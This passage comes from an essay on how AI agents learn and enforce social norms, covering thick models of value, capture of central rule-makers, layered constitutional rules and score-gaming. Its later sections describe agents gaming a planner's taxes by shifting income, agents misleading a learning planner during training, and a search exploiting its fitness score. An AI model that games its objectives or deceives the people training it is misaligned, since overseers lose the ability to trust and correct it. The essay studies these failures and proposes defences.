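An agent that only reads norms will learn a bad one as readily as a good one. If it joined the group that walks around the field, it would do the same. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) want AI systems to have explicit models of what people value and why, which they call thick models of value. A record of someone's choices doesn't show whether they value something or are addicted to it. Written principles leave too much open. For example, "be helpful" doesn't settle whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

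A thick model includes the reasons behind a value or norm, so an agent can check whether enforcing the norm serves the norm's purpose. For example, an AI moderator that understood why a forum bans slurs might not punish members of a minority for using a slur they had reclaimed.

Edelman and colleagues want to align companies, markets and regulators with people's values at the same time as AI agents, because an agent that faithfully serves a harmful company does harm. They differ from Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell mainly over what should guide an agent in an unclear case. Edelman and colleagues favor an explicit model of people's values, while Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell favor a prediction of what the community would punish.

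One method Edelman and colleagues describe is to interview people about what they pay attention to in difficult choices, then ask which of the resulting values are wiser. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair. This is encouraging evidence that the method is legitimate, but it does not show that agents guided by these values would enforce better norms. The researchers acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical. Even an agent that recognised a bad norm would face fines if it resisted alone, so it might still need an institution to change the rule for everyone.

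### Capture and mistakes

A central rule-maker can spread a bad rule to every agent that trusts it. The retailers' association could just as easily declare discounts punishable, and its members' agents could then identify whom to punish. Reliability scores for reports, like those of Ye and Steinhardt, would make enforcement of the bad rule more accurate.

The essay's main safeguards are democratic selection of the members, freedom for retailers not to join, and laws that bind every agent. These would help, but customers harmed by high prices would also need a say in a body that retailers run. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell point out that governments find it harder to abuse their power when ordinary people refuse to carry out unlawful orders. That protection would weaken if agents trained to comply did most of the enforcement. Such agents would need to recognise when an institution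 had exceeded its authority.

An honest rule-maker can also be wrong, or its rules can become outdated. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes two levels of rules for agents that run buildings. Everyday rules, such as the permitted range of temperatures, would be fairly easy to change. Higher rules would govern how agents change the everyday ones, and would be harder to change. A simulation of the building would check each command and block any that broke a rule. Since the simulation could be wrong, Ghoroghi wants audits, published error margins and a right of appeal.

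Making rules hard to change protects them from capture but also prolongs mistakes. One compromise would be to attach conditions to a rule. For example, the evolved constitution could have required full contributions only while the pot's multiplier was above 1.

### What local norms know

Agents may enforce a norm for reasons that a designer can't see. A designer who watched the poisonous berry experiment for only 50 time steps, before the poison took effect, might conclude that the taboo was pointless and lift it, and the agents would then poison themselves.

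But punishment can sustain even a useless norm, so the better response is to lift the rule in a few copies of the group and wait long enough for delayed harm to appear. Designers can also let agents correct a rule that no longer fits. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with evolved rules and letting agents amend them by vote, though they have not tested this. Agents that knew the pot was shrinking could then repeal the duty to contribute. They might also repeal a useful penalty because they disliked incurring it.

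### Gaming the score

Agents can exploit a planner's incentives without helping the group. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the AI Economist, a planner that set taxes to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. The simulated workers learned to shift income from one year to another, which can lower their tax. Suppose the tax is 80% on the first 10 points earned each year and 50% on the rest. A worker that earns 10 points in each of two years pays 16 in tax. One that earns all 20 in a single year pays 13, so it keeps 3 more points without producing more.

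Agents that know a planner is learning from them could also mislead it. For example, agents that prefer red berries might refuse to eat blue ones during training so that the planner underestimates how well a blue field would feed the group.

A search can also exploit its score. One evolved rule in the gridworld was to avoid fighting because this protects "the fitness", the search's name for its score. Avoiding fights was good for the group, but the same search could have found a rule that raised the score but made the agents worse off. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell warn that any objective leaves something out, and that optimising it can take resources away from whatever it omits.

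Designers can make this harder by keeping some measures out of the search and using them only to check its results. In the shrinking public goods game, counting the tokens would have revealed the loss that the score hid. People can also inspect a scheme if it is simple enough to understand. Democratic AI used a planner without memory partly for this reason. This limited what the planner could do but made its policy easier to explain to the people subject to it.
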